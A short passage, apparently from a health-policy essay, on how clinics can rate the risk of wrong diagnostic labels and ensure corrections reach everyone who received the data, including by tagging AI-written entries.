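The criterion that identifies a clinical classification can also sort labels into these groups, but it will sometimes underestimate the harm. A false diagnosis of mild asthma might change nothing at the clinic but still prevent a patient from joining the armed forces. Staff may not know about a patient's plans, so a patient who explains why a label matters should be able to have it treated as high risk.

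When clinics buy software, the contract could require the supplier to tag AI-written entries, log every recipient and send corrections in the same way as the original labels. This will be cheaper than adding these functions later. A small clinic that can't get those terms could at least keep a list of the organisations that regularly receive its data, so that a clerk correcting a wrong diagnosis knows whom to phone.
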